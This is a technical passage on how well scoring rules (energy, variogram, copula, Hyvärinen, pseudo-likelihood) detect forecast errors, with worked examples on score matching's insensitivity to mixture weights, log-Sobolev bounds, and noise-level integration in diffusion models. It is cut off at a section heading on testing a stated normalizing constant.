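BrierLM depends on exact matches, which become rare as texts get longer. In one of the team's tests, the average fell from 21.8 percent for one token to 1.25 percent for four. For passages of 100 tokens, two samples would almost never match each other or the real text, so the estimate would nearly always be zero. The energy score on vectors avoids this problem by giving credit for near misses, but its value depends on how the compression places texts in the vector space.

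### Weak sensitivity to correlation

The main objection to the energy score is that it responds weakly to errors in how variables depend on one another. Pinson and Tastu raised this objection in 2013, in a study of two normally distributed variables. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their finding that the score detected errors in the mean but was less sensitive to errors in the variance and especially in the correlation. In the worst case, forecasting no correlation when the variables were perfectly correlated raised the average score by only 7 percent.

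Ziel and Berk repeated the study and found the same pattern. If both variables have variance 1 and their true correlation is −0.8, a forecaster who reports the true distribution has an expected energy score of 0.843. Reporting a correlation of 0.3, which has the wrong sign, raises the expected score by only about 5 percent, to 0.884. The same mistake raises the expected logarithmic score by 0.83 nats, more than giving a 90 percent chance to an event whose true probability is 50 percent.

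Ziel and Berk nevertheless reject the conclusion that the energy score discriminates poorly, arguing that a percentage change in a score is not a suitable measure of how well it separates a worse forecast from the best one. The percentage also depends on where the score's zero is set. For the same mistake, they report a change of about 175 percent under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations. For normal forecasts, this score is twice the logarithmic score with a constant left out. Putting the constant back reduces the change to about 36 percent without affecting any comparison between forecasters.

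A better test is whether the difference between two forecasters' average scores is large compared with its random variation. Ziel and Berk used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave a ratio of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was 0.4 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions especially well, did only slightly better, reaching that ratio at 0.4 and −0.4.

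In another of their tests, one of three variables always had a large peak, like the electricity use of someone who showers at six, seven or eight each morning. The energy score distinguished the true model from seven alternatives using 32 forecasts. One alternative was a normal distribution with the correct means and correlations, which the Dawid–Sebastiani score cannot distinguish from the true model with any number of forecasts.

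Alexander and colleagues used more realistic distributions and got results less favorable to the energy score. They fitted eight models to daily data on exchange rates, interest rates and commodity indices, with eight series of each. They then treated each model in turn as the true one, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it for each date, and checked how well each scoring rule identified it. A variogram score, a rule based on differences between pairs of variables, did better overall than the energy score. Ziel and Berk's criticism applies to one of the three criteria used, a relative change in score, but another criterion was how often a rule picked the wrong model.

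The energy score also becomes less sensitive to errors in correlation as the number of variables grows. Take 100 variables with variance 1, arranged in 50 independent pairs, and suppose the forecaster makes the mistake above in every pair, giving a correlation of 0.3 when the true one is −0.8. Her logarithmic excess grows from 0.83 to 41 nats, while her excess energy score shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.011, or 0.15 percent of her penalty. This happens because the average squared distance between two points depends only on the means and variances. Correlations affect only how much the distance varies around its typical value, and this variation becomes relatively small when there are many variables.

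If a checker could calculate the average distances exactly, a few dozen outcomes would still be more than enough to expose this forecaster, because her excess would also be large compared with its variation from one outcome to the next. But when the checker estimates the averages from samples, the distance from a single draw to the outcome varies by about 0.8, some 75 times the excess. The checker then needs thousands of draws, pooled over all occasions, to bring the sampling noise below the excess. Consistent with this, Ziel and Berk found in simulations that even 16,384 samples per forecast, the most they used, might be too few for the hardest comparisons. The published weather studies they cite used between 8 and 51 samples per forecast.

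### Rules that look at dependence directly

The variogram score compares the difference between each pair of variables with what the forecast led one to expect:

S(Q, x) = Σ (|xᵢ − xⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j, and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. Alexander and colleagues had the best results with p = 0.5. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this kind of score changes by about 25 percent. It is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who adds ten degrees to the temperature of every city leaves all the differences unchanged, and so pays no penalty for the error.

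Ziel and Berk proposed a copula score, which replaces each value with its percentile in that variable's own distribution and applies the energy score to these percentiles. This leaves only the dependence between variables. They multiply the result by the average CRPS of the individual variables. In the same example, the product changes by 12 percent, more than twice as much as the energy score. However, the plain energy score was more sensitive under the Diebold–Mariano test. The copula score also requires the true distribution of each variable, which a checker does not have, so Ziel and Berk use the ranks of the outcomes over the whole test period instead.

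Graph-based scores such as the one used by Lang and colleagues apply the energy score to small neighborhoods, where it is still sensitive to correlation. By themselves, these scores may not be strictly proper. If no neighborhood contains both London and Tokyo, two forecasts can match on every neighborhood but differ in how the weather in the two cities is related. Lang and colleagues therefore added one tenth of the global energy score, which restores strict propriety for each variable's field. They score temperature, wind and pressure separately, so their score does not assess how different variables at the same place are related.

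A sum of proper scoring rules with positive weights is strictly proper if at least one of the rules is. Adding a variogram or graph score to the energy score therefore gives a strictly proper score, but the choice of weights depends on which errors the checker considers important.

### Drawing samples from an energy function

FGN and CALM produce samples directly by feeding random numbers through a network once per step, and neither has an energy function. If a forecaster publishes an energy function instead, others can use it only to compare the plausibility of outcomes they already have.

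The standard way to draw samples from an energy function is a Markov chain, a random walk through the possible outcomes. The Metropolis method starts at any outcome and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every change that lowers the energy. It accepts a change that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE), and otherwise stays at the current outcome. The acceptance probability depends only on the energy difference, so Z cancels. If the walk can reach every outcome, the share of time it spends in each region approaches the model's probability for that region.

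This may take far too long. If an energy barrier 20 units high separates two likely regions, the density at the top is about two billionths of the density at the bottom, and a walk that moves in small steps will rarely cross. A walk that has never left the first region can look as if it has settled, so the checker may not notice that the second region is missing.

A faster sampler would not escape the difficulty of computing Z. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that approximate sampling and approximate counting are about equally hard for a broad class of problems, namely those in which fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Counting corresponds here to computing Z. For a model of 100 yes-or-no variables, the argument from samples to Z goes as follows:

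1. Draw 10,000 samples and record how often the first variable takes its more common value.
2. Fix the variable at that value, draw 10,000 new samples of the rest, and do the same for the second variable.
3. Continue until all 100 variables are fixed. The product of the 100 recorded frequencies estimates the probability of the resulting outcome.
4. Divide the outcome's weight by this probability to get Z.

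Each frequency is about one half or more, so its relative error is at most about 1 percent. The errors are independent, and together they leave Z uncertain by about 10 percent after a million samples. Conversely, someone who can approximate Z with some variables fixed can use it to draw samples. She divides the total weight of the outcomes in which the first variable is "yes" by the total weight of all outcomes, which gives the approximate probability of "yes". She then draws the first variable with that probability, fixes it and does the same for the next.

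When Z is hard to approximate, efficient sampling is therefore usually infeasible too. For example, in the models that encode a logic puzzle in their energy, one good sample would usually reveal a solution. But Markov chains work well for many practical models.

A checker can apply the energy score to an energy function by running the Markov chain herself to draw samples. If she stops the chain too early, she scores a distribution that the forecaster never reported, and an honest forecaster may get a worse score because of the checker's error. Alternatively, the forecaster can supply a separate network that generates samples quickly. The energy score then evaluates the network's distribution, and the checker still has to find out whether it matches that of the published energy function.

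## Whether a good score guarantees accurate probabilities

Under their stated conditions, the logarithmic, energy and Hyvärinen scores all give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. People who act on a forecast also need to know how wrong its probabilities can be when its excess score is small. Pinsker's inequality bounds this error for the logarithmic score. For the Hyvärinen score, the possible error depends on the shape of the forecast. If the forecast has well-separated peaks, its probabilities can be badly wrong even when its excess score is close to zero.

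### Two peaks with the wrong weights

Suppose an outcome has a 90 percent chance of coming from a normal distribution with mean −5 and a 10 percent chance of coming from one with mean 5, and both distributions have variance 1. A forecaster gets both means and variances right but gives each distribution a weight of one half. She therefore puts the chance of a positive outcome at 50 percent, when it is 10 percent.

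| Rule | Excess score | Outcomes needed to expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.37 nats | about 13 |
| Energy | 1.42 | about 10 |
| Hyvärinen | 0.0000046 | about 10 million |

The last column compares her average penalty with that of the true distribution. It gives the number of outcomes at which the expected difference is twice its standard error.

The peaks barely overlap, so the logarithmic excess is almost exactly 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. For a single variable, the energy excess is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative probabilities. These differ by 0.4 over most of the gap between the peaks, and the integral is 0.16 × (10 − 2/√π) = 1.42.

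For the Hyvärinen score, let r(x) be the probability that an outcome at x came from the right-hand peak. The log-density gradient of such a mixture is

−x − 5 + 10r(x),

so the gradients of the forecast and the truth differ by ten times the difference in r. Near either peak, r is almost exactly 0 or 1 whatever the weights are. Only in the middle do the weights matter. At x = 0, r is 0.5 under the forecast and 0.1 under the truth, so the gradients differ by 4. Outside the interval from −1 to 1, they differ by less than 0.004. Only about one outcome in 30,000 falls inside that interval, and a sample of 10,000 has a 73 percent chance of containing none.

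The problem gets worse quickly as the peaks move apart. With peaks at −m and m and the same weights, the Hyvärinen excess is roughly 0.63mφ(m), where φ is the standard normal density. This excess is 0.008 for peaks at −3 and 3, and about 5 × 10⁻²² for peaks at −10 and 10. The logarithmic excess stays close to 0.37 in both cases.

Both densities are positive everywhere, so the Hyvärinen score is still strictly proper, and with unlimited data the true distribution would score best. In *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, Zhang, Key and colleagues (2022) distinguish this practical failure from the loss of strict propriety that occurs when the region of positive density consists of separate pieces.

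### How researchers found the problem

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*, noted that score matching is "completely blind" to the relative mass of two components that do not overlap. When the density between two components is nearly zero, they added, the data will generally contain too little evidence to weight them. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon suggested the same year that multiple peaks would cause difficulties for score matching.

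Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) brought these observations together in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*. They showed that for two normal components, the Hyvärinen excess tends to zero as the separation grows, whatever the true and forecast weights. In one of their examples, the true weights were equal, and a forecast with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 had an excess of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. They also showed that a false peak can add very little to the excess. When every outcome came from one peak, a model that put 99.9 percent of its probability on a second, distant peak had an excess of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

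The effect also appears in trained neural networks. Zhang and colleagues used score matching to fit a neural energy function to two-dimensional data from four normal peaks with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They computed Z numerically and found a logarithmic excess of 3.52 nats, whereas a forecast with the right peaks and equal weights would have an excess of only 0.11 nats. This was a single demonstration, but *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) still describes the problem as the chief limitation of energy functions trained in this way. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar result for a regression model with two hidden groups. At any fixed level of added noise, the training signal about the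 groups' sizes vanishes as the groups move apart.

Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that some uses do not depend on the relative weights of the peaks. Removing noise from an image, for example, requires only the local shape of the density. Neural networks have many equivalent parameter settings that make identical predictions, so a method that finds only one of several equivalent peaks may predict just as well. *When Scores Learn Geometry* argues that score-based methods succeed because they learn where the data lie. At a low noise level σ, the gradients provide stronger information about where the data lie than about how probability is spread there, by a factor proportional to 1/σ².

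These replies hold for generating plausible images or cleaning up noisy ones, but not for estimating the chance of a flood if floods and ordinary weather form separate peaks. OuYang and colleagues list several uses in physics and machine learning that require no normalizing constant, such as correcting the output of an imperfect sampler. Those uses still depend on the energy difference between peaks, so an error in the peaks' relative weights matters even when the value of Z does not.

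### A bound that depends on the forecast

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, explain when a small Hyvärinen excess does imply accurate probabilities. For every smooth true density,

logarithmic excess ≤ 2C × Hyvärinen excess,

where C is the log-Sobolev constant of the forecast. This constant is the smallest number for which the inequality holds whatever the truth is. For a standard normal forecast, C is one half. If the true distribution is the same bell curve shifted by δ, both excesses equal δ²/2, so the bound is exact.

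A random process called Langevin dynamics explains why the constant varies so much. Many points start out scattered according to the true distribution, and each drifts downhill on the forecaster's energy function while random noise pushes it around. The points' distribution gradually turns into the forecast. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two starts at the logarithmic excess and falls toward zero, at every moment at a rate equal to the Fisher divergence, which is twice the Hyvärinen excess.

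If points can move easily between all the likely regions, the divergence falls quickly whenever it is large, so a slow fall means that little divergence remains. If a high energy barrier separates two regions, points settle within each region and almost never cross, so the divergence falls slowly even though much of it remains. In the two-peak example, the divergence is 0.37 nats and it is falling by about 0.000009 nats per unit of time. At that rate, the process would need about 40,000 units of time to reach the forecast.

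From the same figures, C is at least 40,000 for this forecast, compared with one half for a single standard normal. For peaks at −10 and 10, it exceeds 10²⁰. With C at 40,000, a checker would need a Hyvärinen excess below 0.00000025 to guarantee a logarithmic excess of no more than 0.02 nats.

The constant C is modest for many single-peaked forecasts. If the energy function curves upward by at least α in every direction at every point, C is at most 1/(2α), however many variables there are. With α = 1, a Hyvärinen excess of 0.02 implies a logarithmic excess of at most 0.02 nats, so every event probability is correct to within 0.1. But if the forecast's tails are as heavy as those of exp(−|x|), no finite constant exists, even if the forecast has a single peak.

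When the peaks are far apart, a checker can trust a forecast with a small Hyvärinen excess about what happens within a region, but not about which region the outcome will fall in. In *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues (2022) compared two distributions with normal peaks at −m and m, one with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and the other with equal weights. The Fisher divergence is at most 4m²exp(−m²/2), but the largest error in an event probability does not shrink to zero as m grows. Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret a small Fisher divergence as a sign that the shape of each peak is right. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) describes a precise version for mixtures of normal distributions, which covers every component that has a substantial share of the probability.

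### Can the checker bound the constant?

Koehler and colleagues emphasize that C depends on the forecast, not on the unknown true distribution. The forecaster has published her energy function, so a checker can study it before seeing any outcomes. If he proves that it curves upward by at least α everywhere, he has a guarantee for every smooth true distribution.

He can also allow some bumps in the energy function. If it is the sum of such a curve and a bounded term whose highest and lowest values differ by b, the constant grows by a factor of at most e^b. This factor is about 7.4 for b = 2 and more than 160,000 for b = 12, which is about the height of the barrier in the two-peak example.

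This is better than relying on the forecaster's word, but it has two limits. First, a minimum curvature is easy to prove for simple formulas but usually very hard to prove for a large neural network, where a search over many variables may miss a narrow barrier. Second, the same constant C governs how quickly Langevin dynamics reaches the forecast distribution, so when C is small, the checker could usually also draw good samples and use them to estimate Z. The Hyvärinen score would still save him that computation, but the guarantee is weakest for the forecasts whose normalizing constants are hardest to find.

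Knowledge about the true distribution can also help. Koehler and colleagues define a restricted constant that only has to cover a chosen class of true distributions. For instance, if two peaks are known to have equal weights by symmetry, errors in the weights cannot occur, and the restricted constant can be small despite a high barrier. Without such knowledge, a checker has to use the full constant.

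### How much data score matching needs

The same constants determine how well a modeler can learn from limited data. Suppose she has a class of models that contains the truth, and chooses the one with the lowest average Hyvärinen penalty on n outcomes. Koehler and colleagues prove that the expected logarithmic excess of her choice is at most

4CRₙ,

where C is now the largest log-Sobolev constant in the class. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity of the penalties. To define it, give each of the n outcomes a random plus or minus sign and find the model whose penalties best match the signs. A class that can match random signs closely can also fit accidents in the data. For a normal distribution whose unknown mean lies within a fixed distance of zero, Rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

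For large samples, they compare score matching with maximum likelihood in exponential families. In such a family, the log density is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the outcome, called statistics, minus log Z. The modeler estimates the weights. The comparison uses the Poincaré constant, the smallest number K such that

variance of f ≤ K × average squared slope of f

for every smooth function f. A function that is 0 on one peak, 1 on another and changes only in the empty space between them has a large variance and a tiny average slope, so separated peaks make K enormous. The variance of the score matching estimates is at most 2K² times the square of the maximum likelihood variance, times a factor that grows when the statistics change sharply.

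They also prove a result in the other direction, for a density with peaks near −a and a. They add a statistic that switches smoothly from 0 to 1 between the peaks, so that its weight controls the balance between them. For some combination of the parameters, the variance of score matching is then at least c·exp(a²/8) times that of maximum likelihood, where c is a positive constant. Doubling a from 4 to 8 multiplies this lower bound by about 400.

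For two normal peaks at −5 and 5 with equal true weights, where only the weights are unknown, the score matching estimate has about 600,000 times the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples. Maximum likelihood in effect counts the outcomes near each peak. With 10,000 outcomes, it estimates a weight of one half with a standard error of half a percentage point. Score matching would need about six billion outcomes for the same precision.

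Koehler and colleagues' simulations support this account and also show its limits:

- They fitted a two-peaked density with a statistic for the balance between the peaks, using 100,000 outcomes and values of a from 1 to 7. Score matching became much less accurate than maximum likelihood as a grew, and nearly all of its error concerned the balance.
- When they removed that statistic, score matching did about as well as maximum likelihood at every separation. The barrier was just as high, but the model no longer had a balance to estimate.
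- In a single-peaked density with an added ripple, sin(ωx), score matching became steadily worse at estimating the ripple's strength as ω grew. Maximum likelihood remained accurate. Rapidly changing gradients therefore cause trouble even without separate peaks.
- They trained a neural network with 2,048 hidden units for 300,000 steps, always on new data. It learned a mixture of two nearby normal peaks correctly. When the peaks were far apart, it learned both shapes almost perfectly and got their weights wrong.

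The last experiment matters most to someone checking a model because the network had fresh data at every step, so the failure did not come from memorizing a small sample. The average penalty was also close to its minimum, so the error was not visible in the score.

*Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) examines estimates of the relative weight of two normal peaks whose means are known. With peaks at −5 and 5, it plots the average penalty for each possible weight on one sample. The Hyvärinen curve is almost flat, while the logarithmic curve has a clear minimum at about the right weight. The paper also proves an error bound for score matching that gets worse as the peaks separate. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues,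 2026) shows that, for mixtures, adding noise at several levels can recover much of the lost information.

Score matching can match maximum likelihood exactly, as it does for a normal distribution. According to *The geometry of Stein's method of moments (2026)*, this happens in large samples only if the two methods lead to the same estimating equations. But maximum likelihood has an advantage only when it can be computed. Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues point out that for the polynomial energy functions of Pabbaraju and colleagues, score matching is about as precise as maximum likelihood, which cannot be computed efficiently there. Separated peaks therefore ruin score matching only if the model is also flexible enough to change the balance between them.

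### The parallel for yes-or-no variables

Koehler and colleagues prove a similar bound for pseudo-likelihood, which scores each variable given all the others:

logarithmic excess ≤ A × pseudo-likelihood excess.

The constant A is again a property of the forecast. It is closely related to the speed of another random process, Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks one variable at random and redraws it from its forecast distribution given the others. If each variable weakly influences the rest, the process quickly reaches all likely outcomes and A is modest. If a modeler minimizes the pseudo-likelihood penalty on n outcomes, the expected logarithmic excess is at most 2ARₙ, with A and Rₙ defined for the class as before. Ratio matching has a bound of the same form under a stricter condition.

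Two days of weather are enough to show how A can become large. Suppose the weather nearly always stays the same from today to tomorrow:

| Today | Tomorrow | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 0.899 | 0.499 |
| Dry | Wet | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wet | Dry | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wet | Wet | 0.099 | 0.499 |

The forecast puts the chance of rain today at 50 percent, when the true chance is 10 percent. Its logarithmic excess is 0.37 nats, but its pseudo-likelihood excess is only 0.002, so A is at least 180. The pseudo-likelihood excess is small because the forecast predicts today's weather almost perfectly given tomorrow's, and only the one occasion in 500 when the weather changes provides information about the balance between dry and wet spells. A can be far larger with many variables that usually agree, because changing one variable at a time to get from one likely outcome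 to the other requires several unlikely steps.

Matsubara and colleagues used a mixture of two Poisson distributions to show that their penalty for counts has the same weakness. Estimating the mixture's weights with this penalty can take far more data than it should.

### A rare, distant outcome

The energy score easily detects a large error in the weights of two peaks, but the comparison changes when one weight is small. Suppose a river gauge reads 0 meters in an ordinary year and 10 meters in a year when an upstream dam fails, and the dam has a 1 percent chance of failing each year.

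| Forecast chance of failure | Logarithmic excess | Energy excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.014 nats | 0.00081 meters |
| 0 | infinite | 0.00100 meters |

With two possible readings, the energy excess is the distance between them times the squared error in the probability, here 10(q − p)². Giving the failure zero probability therefore produces only a slightly larger excess than giving it a tenth of its true probability. Reporting 50.9 percent when the truth is 50 percent would produce the same energy excess as the first forecast, because the probability is again off by 0.9 percentage points. Its logarithmic excess would be 0.00016 nats, almost 90 times smaller than that of the first forecast.

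The better rule for scoring this error depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose a town can spend 1 million dollars a year on protection that prevents a loss of 200 million dollars. It should do so if the annual chance of that loss is above 0.5 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent but the town relies on the forecast of 0.1 percent, it will skip the protection and face an expected loss of 2 million dollars a year instead of spending 1 million. For someone whose possible losses are similar in size to the cost of avoiding them, the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent rarely changes a decision.

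The logarithmic score gives a larger excess, but its penalties also vary more, so it does not reveal the error much faster. By the standard used in the two-peak table, distinguishing the 0.1 percent forecast from the truth takes about 1,100 years of readings with the logarithmic score and about 2,000 with the energy score. Both rules still require observations of the rare event. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* also cautions that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

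The Hyvärinen score needs a density, so suppose that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 meter blurs both readings. If the forecaster gives the distant peak a weight of 0.001, her Hyvärinen excess is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If she leaves the peak out, her excess is 0.5, because the gradients of the true and forecast log densities differ by 10 at the readings that follow a dam failure. Her logarithmic excess is then 0.44 nats, finite because her remaining bell curve has a tiny positive density even at 10 meters. The Hyvärinen score thus penalizes a forecaster heavily for omitting a possibility but hardly at all for making it ten times too unlikely.

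Under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can score well and still give inaccurate probabilities for rare extremes. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions (2019)* shows that a forecast whose tail has the wrong shape can have almost the same expected CRPS as the true distribution, even when the score gives extra weight to extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts (2024)* reports that in 2019 Brehmer and Strokorb extended this finding to all proper scoring rules, including the logarithmic score.

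Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster can score almost perfectly and still be far off, in relative terms, about the probability of a rare event. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and her forecast mixes in a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with a weight of 0.0001. Her density is never less than 0.9999 times the true one, so her expected score is within about 0.0001 nats of the best possible. But she puts the chance of an outcome above 10 at about three in a million, more than 10¹⁷ times the true chance. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which limits only the absolute error in a probability.

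### What a small energy excess guarantees

Unlike the logarithmic score, the energy score gives no general guarantee that the probabilities of events are accurate. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1, recorded to three decimal places, is equally likely to be any value that ends in an odd digit. A forecaster instead spreads her probability evenly over the values that end in an even digit. Her logarithmic excess is infinite because she gives zero probability to every value that can occur. But her energy excess is only 0.000002, because each value she predicts is within 0.001 of one that can occur.

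The Hyvärinen score has the opposite weakness. A fine ripple in the density changes the gradients sharply and can make the score much worse, while a change in how probability is divided between distant regions barely affects it. The energy score heavily penalizes probability in the wrong region but only lightly penalizes probability displaced by a small distance.

For a single quantity, a small energy excess still limits the range of thresholds at which the forecast probability can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecast of a river's level has an energy excess of 0.0001 meters. The forecast probability that the river exceeds a given level can then be wrong by 0.1 or more only for levels that together span at most 1 centimeter, since 0.0001/0.1² = 0.01 meters. Someone deciding how high to build a bank can therefore rely on the probability to within 0.1 at almost every height. With many variables,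 the energy score responds weakly to errors in correlation, so a small excess is much less informative about joint events, such as two rivers flooding on the same day.

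## Whether added noise or an estimated constant closes the gap

The Hyvärinen score hardly penalizes wrong weights on separated regions, because so few outcomes fall between them. Researchers have tried two fixes. One adds noise to the outcomes and the forecast until the regions overlap, and scores the forecast at every noise level. The other requires the forecaster to state the normalizing constant Z, then tests the stated value. Both can in principle recover the guarantees of the logarithmic score, but they bring back much of the computation that the Hyvärinen score avoids.

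### Adding up the excess over noise levels

Let P_t and Q_t be the true distribution and the forecast after adding independent normal noise of variance t to every variable. Lyu (2012), in *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching*, proved that as t grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls at a rate equal to half their Fisher divergence F. *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) integrates this over all noise levels:

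D(P‖Q) = ½ ∫₀^∞ F(P_t‖Q_t) dt.

Half the Fisher divergence is the Hyvärinen excess. The logarithmic excess is therefore the Hyvärinen excess added up over all amounts of noise variance.

The proof for one variable takes a few lines. Added noise spreads a density in the way heat spreads along a rod, so ∂p/∂t = ½p″, and likewise for q. The divergence therefore changes at the rate

½∫ p″ log(p/q) dx − ½∫ (p/q) q″ dx.

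Integrating both terms by parts gives −½∫ p ((log p)′ − (log q)′)² dx, which is minus half the Fisher divergence.

In the earlier example with normal peaks at −5 and 5, the true weights were 90 and 10 percent and the forecaster gave 50 percent to each. Noise makes her error far more visible:

| Standard deviation of added noise | Hyvärinen excess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000046 |
| 1 | 0.0008 |
| 2.6 | 0.011 |
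| 5 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.0006 |

The excess is largest when the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6, where it is about 2,300 times the excess without noise. Added up over all noise variances, the excess equals the logarithmic excess, 0.37 nats. About half of this total comes from noise with a standard deviation above 5.

Koehler and colleagues give a short proof that a small step of Langevin dynamics, the random process behind the bound in the previous section, reduces the divergence exactly as much as adding a little noise to both distributions does. After that, the two processes differ. Langevin dynamics leaves the forecast unchanged, so its points still have to cross the energy barrier, whereas added noise gradually removes the barrier.

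A similar formula holds for each outcome x. The logarithmic penalty −log q(x) equals the Hyvärinen penalty on the noisy outcome, averaged over the noise and integrated over noise variances from 0 to T, plus the average logarithmic penalty at variance T. For large T, the noised forecast is close to a normal distribution, whose normalizing constant is known. A checker who could calculate all these averages would therefore have the logarithmic score, and could expose the two-peak forecaster with about 13 outcomes instead of 10 million.

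### What the identity requires

Lyu assumes that the noised densities are smooth and fall off quickly, with logarithms that grow no faster than a polynomial. Adding any amount of normal noise makes a density smooth and positive, so this condition is less restrictive than it seems. The sum over noise levels can therefore be used for waiting times, where the original Hyvärinen score fails.

The two distributions must also become indistinguishable as the noise grows without limit, which *Mutual Information Estimation via Score-to-Fisher Bridge for Nonlinear Gaussian Noise Channels* (2025) states as an assumption. This holds if both have finite variances. But a checker has to stop at a finite noise level, and the sum then misses whatever divergence remains. In the two-peak example, stopping at a noise standard deviation of 10 leaves out about 0.07 of the 0.37 nats.

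Luo and Hashemi show that, in a regression model with two hidden groups, score matching summed over the whole range of noise levels is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. The result assumes that the last noise level rises with the amount of data, so that the signal remaining there shrinks to zero.

### How well diffusion models recover weights

Diffusion models are already trained with score matching at many noise levels. Dennehy and colleagues asked when this training gets the weights of separated peaks right. Their sensitivity index is the smallest value of

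(average squared gradient error over noise levels) / (error in the weight)²,

taken over all wrong weights. If the index is L and the average squared gradient error is δ, the weight is off by at most √(δ/L).

They prove that for two normal peaks of equal spread, the index stays above a positive number that does not depend on the number of variables. The theorem assumes a linear noise schedule, in which the rate of adding noise rises steadily with time. The proof also weights all times equally, while the loss they use elsewhere gives more weight to the noisier levels.

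The theorem guarantees a much smaller index than they calculated. For peaks 9 standard deviations apart, they calculated an index of at least 0.37 whatever the true weight, so the squared error in the weight is at most 2.7 times δ. With the schedule from their experiments, a true weight of one half and candidate weights between 10 and 90 percent, the theorem's formula gives only 0.0056. For a true weight of 1 percent and candidates down to 1 percent, it gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is useless in practice. Even an index of 0.37 leaves the weights of rare events uncertain. If δ is 0.0001, a peak with a true weight of 1 percent could have any forecast weight up to 2.6 percent.

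Dennehy and colleagues also tested a trained network on handwritten digits, 40 percent ones and 60 percent eights, with each image compressed to 12 numbers. With the linear schedule, the generated digits matched these proportions to within a relative error of 1 percent. The team then changed the schedule to pass quickly through the noise levels at which the two groups merge. This cut the index by a factor of ten, and the relative error rose to 31 percent. The individual digits looked as good as before, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

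Both cases used the same network, and the new schedule changed only how samples were generated, which took 100 steps. In a separate test on normal peaks with exact gradients, schedules with a low index again distorted the peaks' weights but not their positions or shapes. Coarse steps alone can therefore cause the error, and methods that speed up generation by taking fewer steps may be prone to it.

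A checker who scores gradients directly can avoid this problem by weighting each level by the noise variance it adds, as the integral identity does. The total then depends only on the range of noise, not on how quickly a schedule passes through it. The index is less useful to a checker because calculating it requires the true weight and the true gradients.

### The catch for an energy function

A forecaster who publishes one energy function has not published its noised versions. With weights w(x) = exp(−E(x)), the noised density at y is proportional to

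∫ w(x) exp(−‖y − x‖²/2t) dx,

which is a new integral for every y and every t. Leban (2025), in *Energy-Tweedie*, reviews the standard formula for its log-density gradient: (m − y)/t, where m is the average of the original outcomes x that could have produced y. To estimate m, the checker has to draw samples with weights w(x) exp(−‖y − x‖²/2t).

Sampling is easy for small t, because the bowl-shaped term added around y outweighs any bumps in the energy. For the two-peak forecast, the combined energy is guaranteed to have a single minimum only if t is below 1/24. The error in the weights is easiest to see at a variance of about 7, where the checker must again sample from two separated regions. No general shortcut can exist, because the single-outcome formula would turn an efficient method for computing the noised gradients into an efficient method for computing log Z.

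Diffusion models avoid these integrals by training a network to output a gradient for each noise level. They produce samples by starting from noise and following the gradients back. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that the logarithmic excess of the samples' distribution is at most the sum of the Hyvärinen excesses, weighted as in the identity, plus a term for the last noise level. The bound holds even if the gradients do not all come from noised versions of one density. It becomes an equality if they do and the process starts from that density's last noised version, which Song and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve in practice.

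They also give an upper bound on the logarithmic penalty for each outcome, so a checker can grade the sampler on real data. In experiments on small images, the average bound was at most 0.13 bits per number above the log loss of a closely related distribution whose density they could compute. On CIFAR-10, a standard image set, they trained with the identity's weights and a less noisy way of choosing levels. This reduced that log loss from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per number, but a measure of image quality got worse.

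The guarantee covers the sampler but not the energy function. Suppose the two-peak forecaster publishes correct gradients at every positive noise level, along with an energy function that gives the peaks equal weights. Her samples will be right and her total penalty almost as low as possible, but anyone who uses the energy function to compare the two regions will be misled. Checking whether the levels satisfy the equation for spreading noise would not help, since OuYang and colleagues show that such checks are also insensitive to the weights.

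### Testing a stated constant

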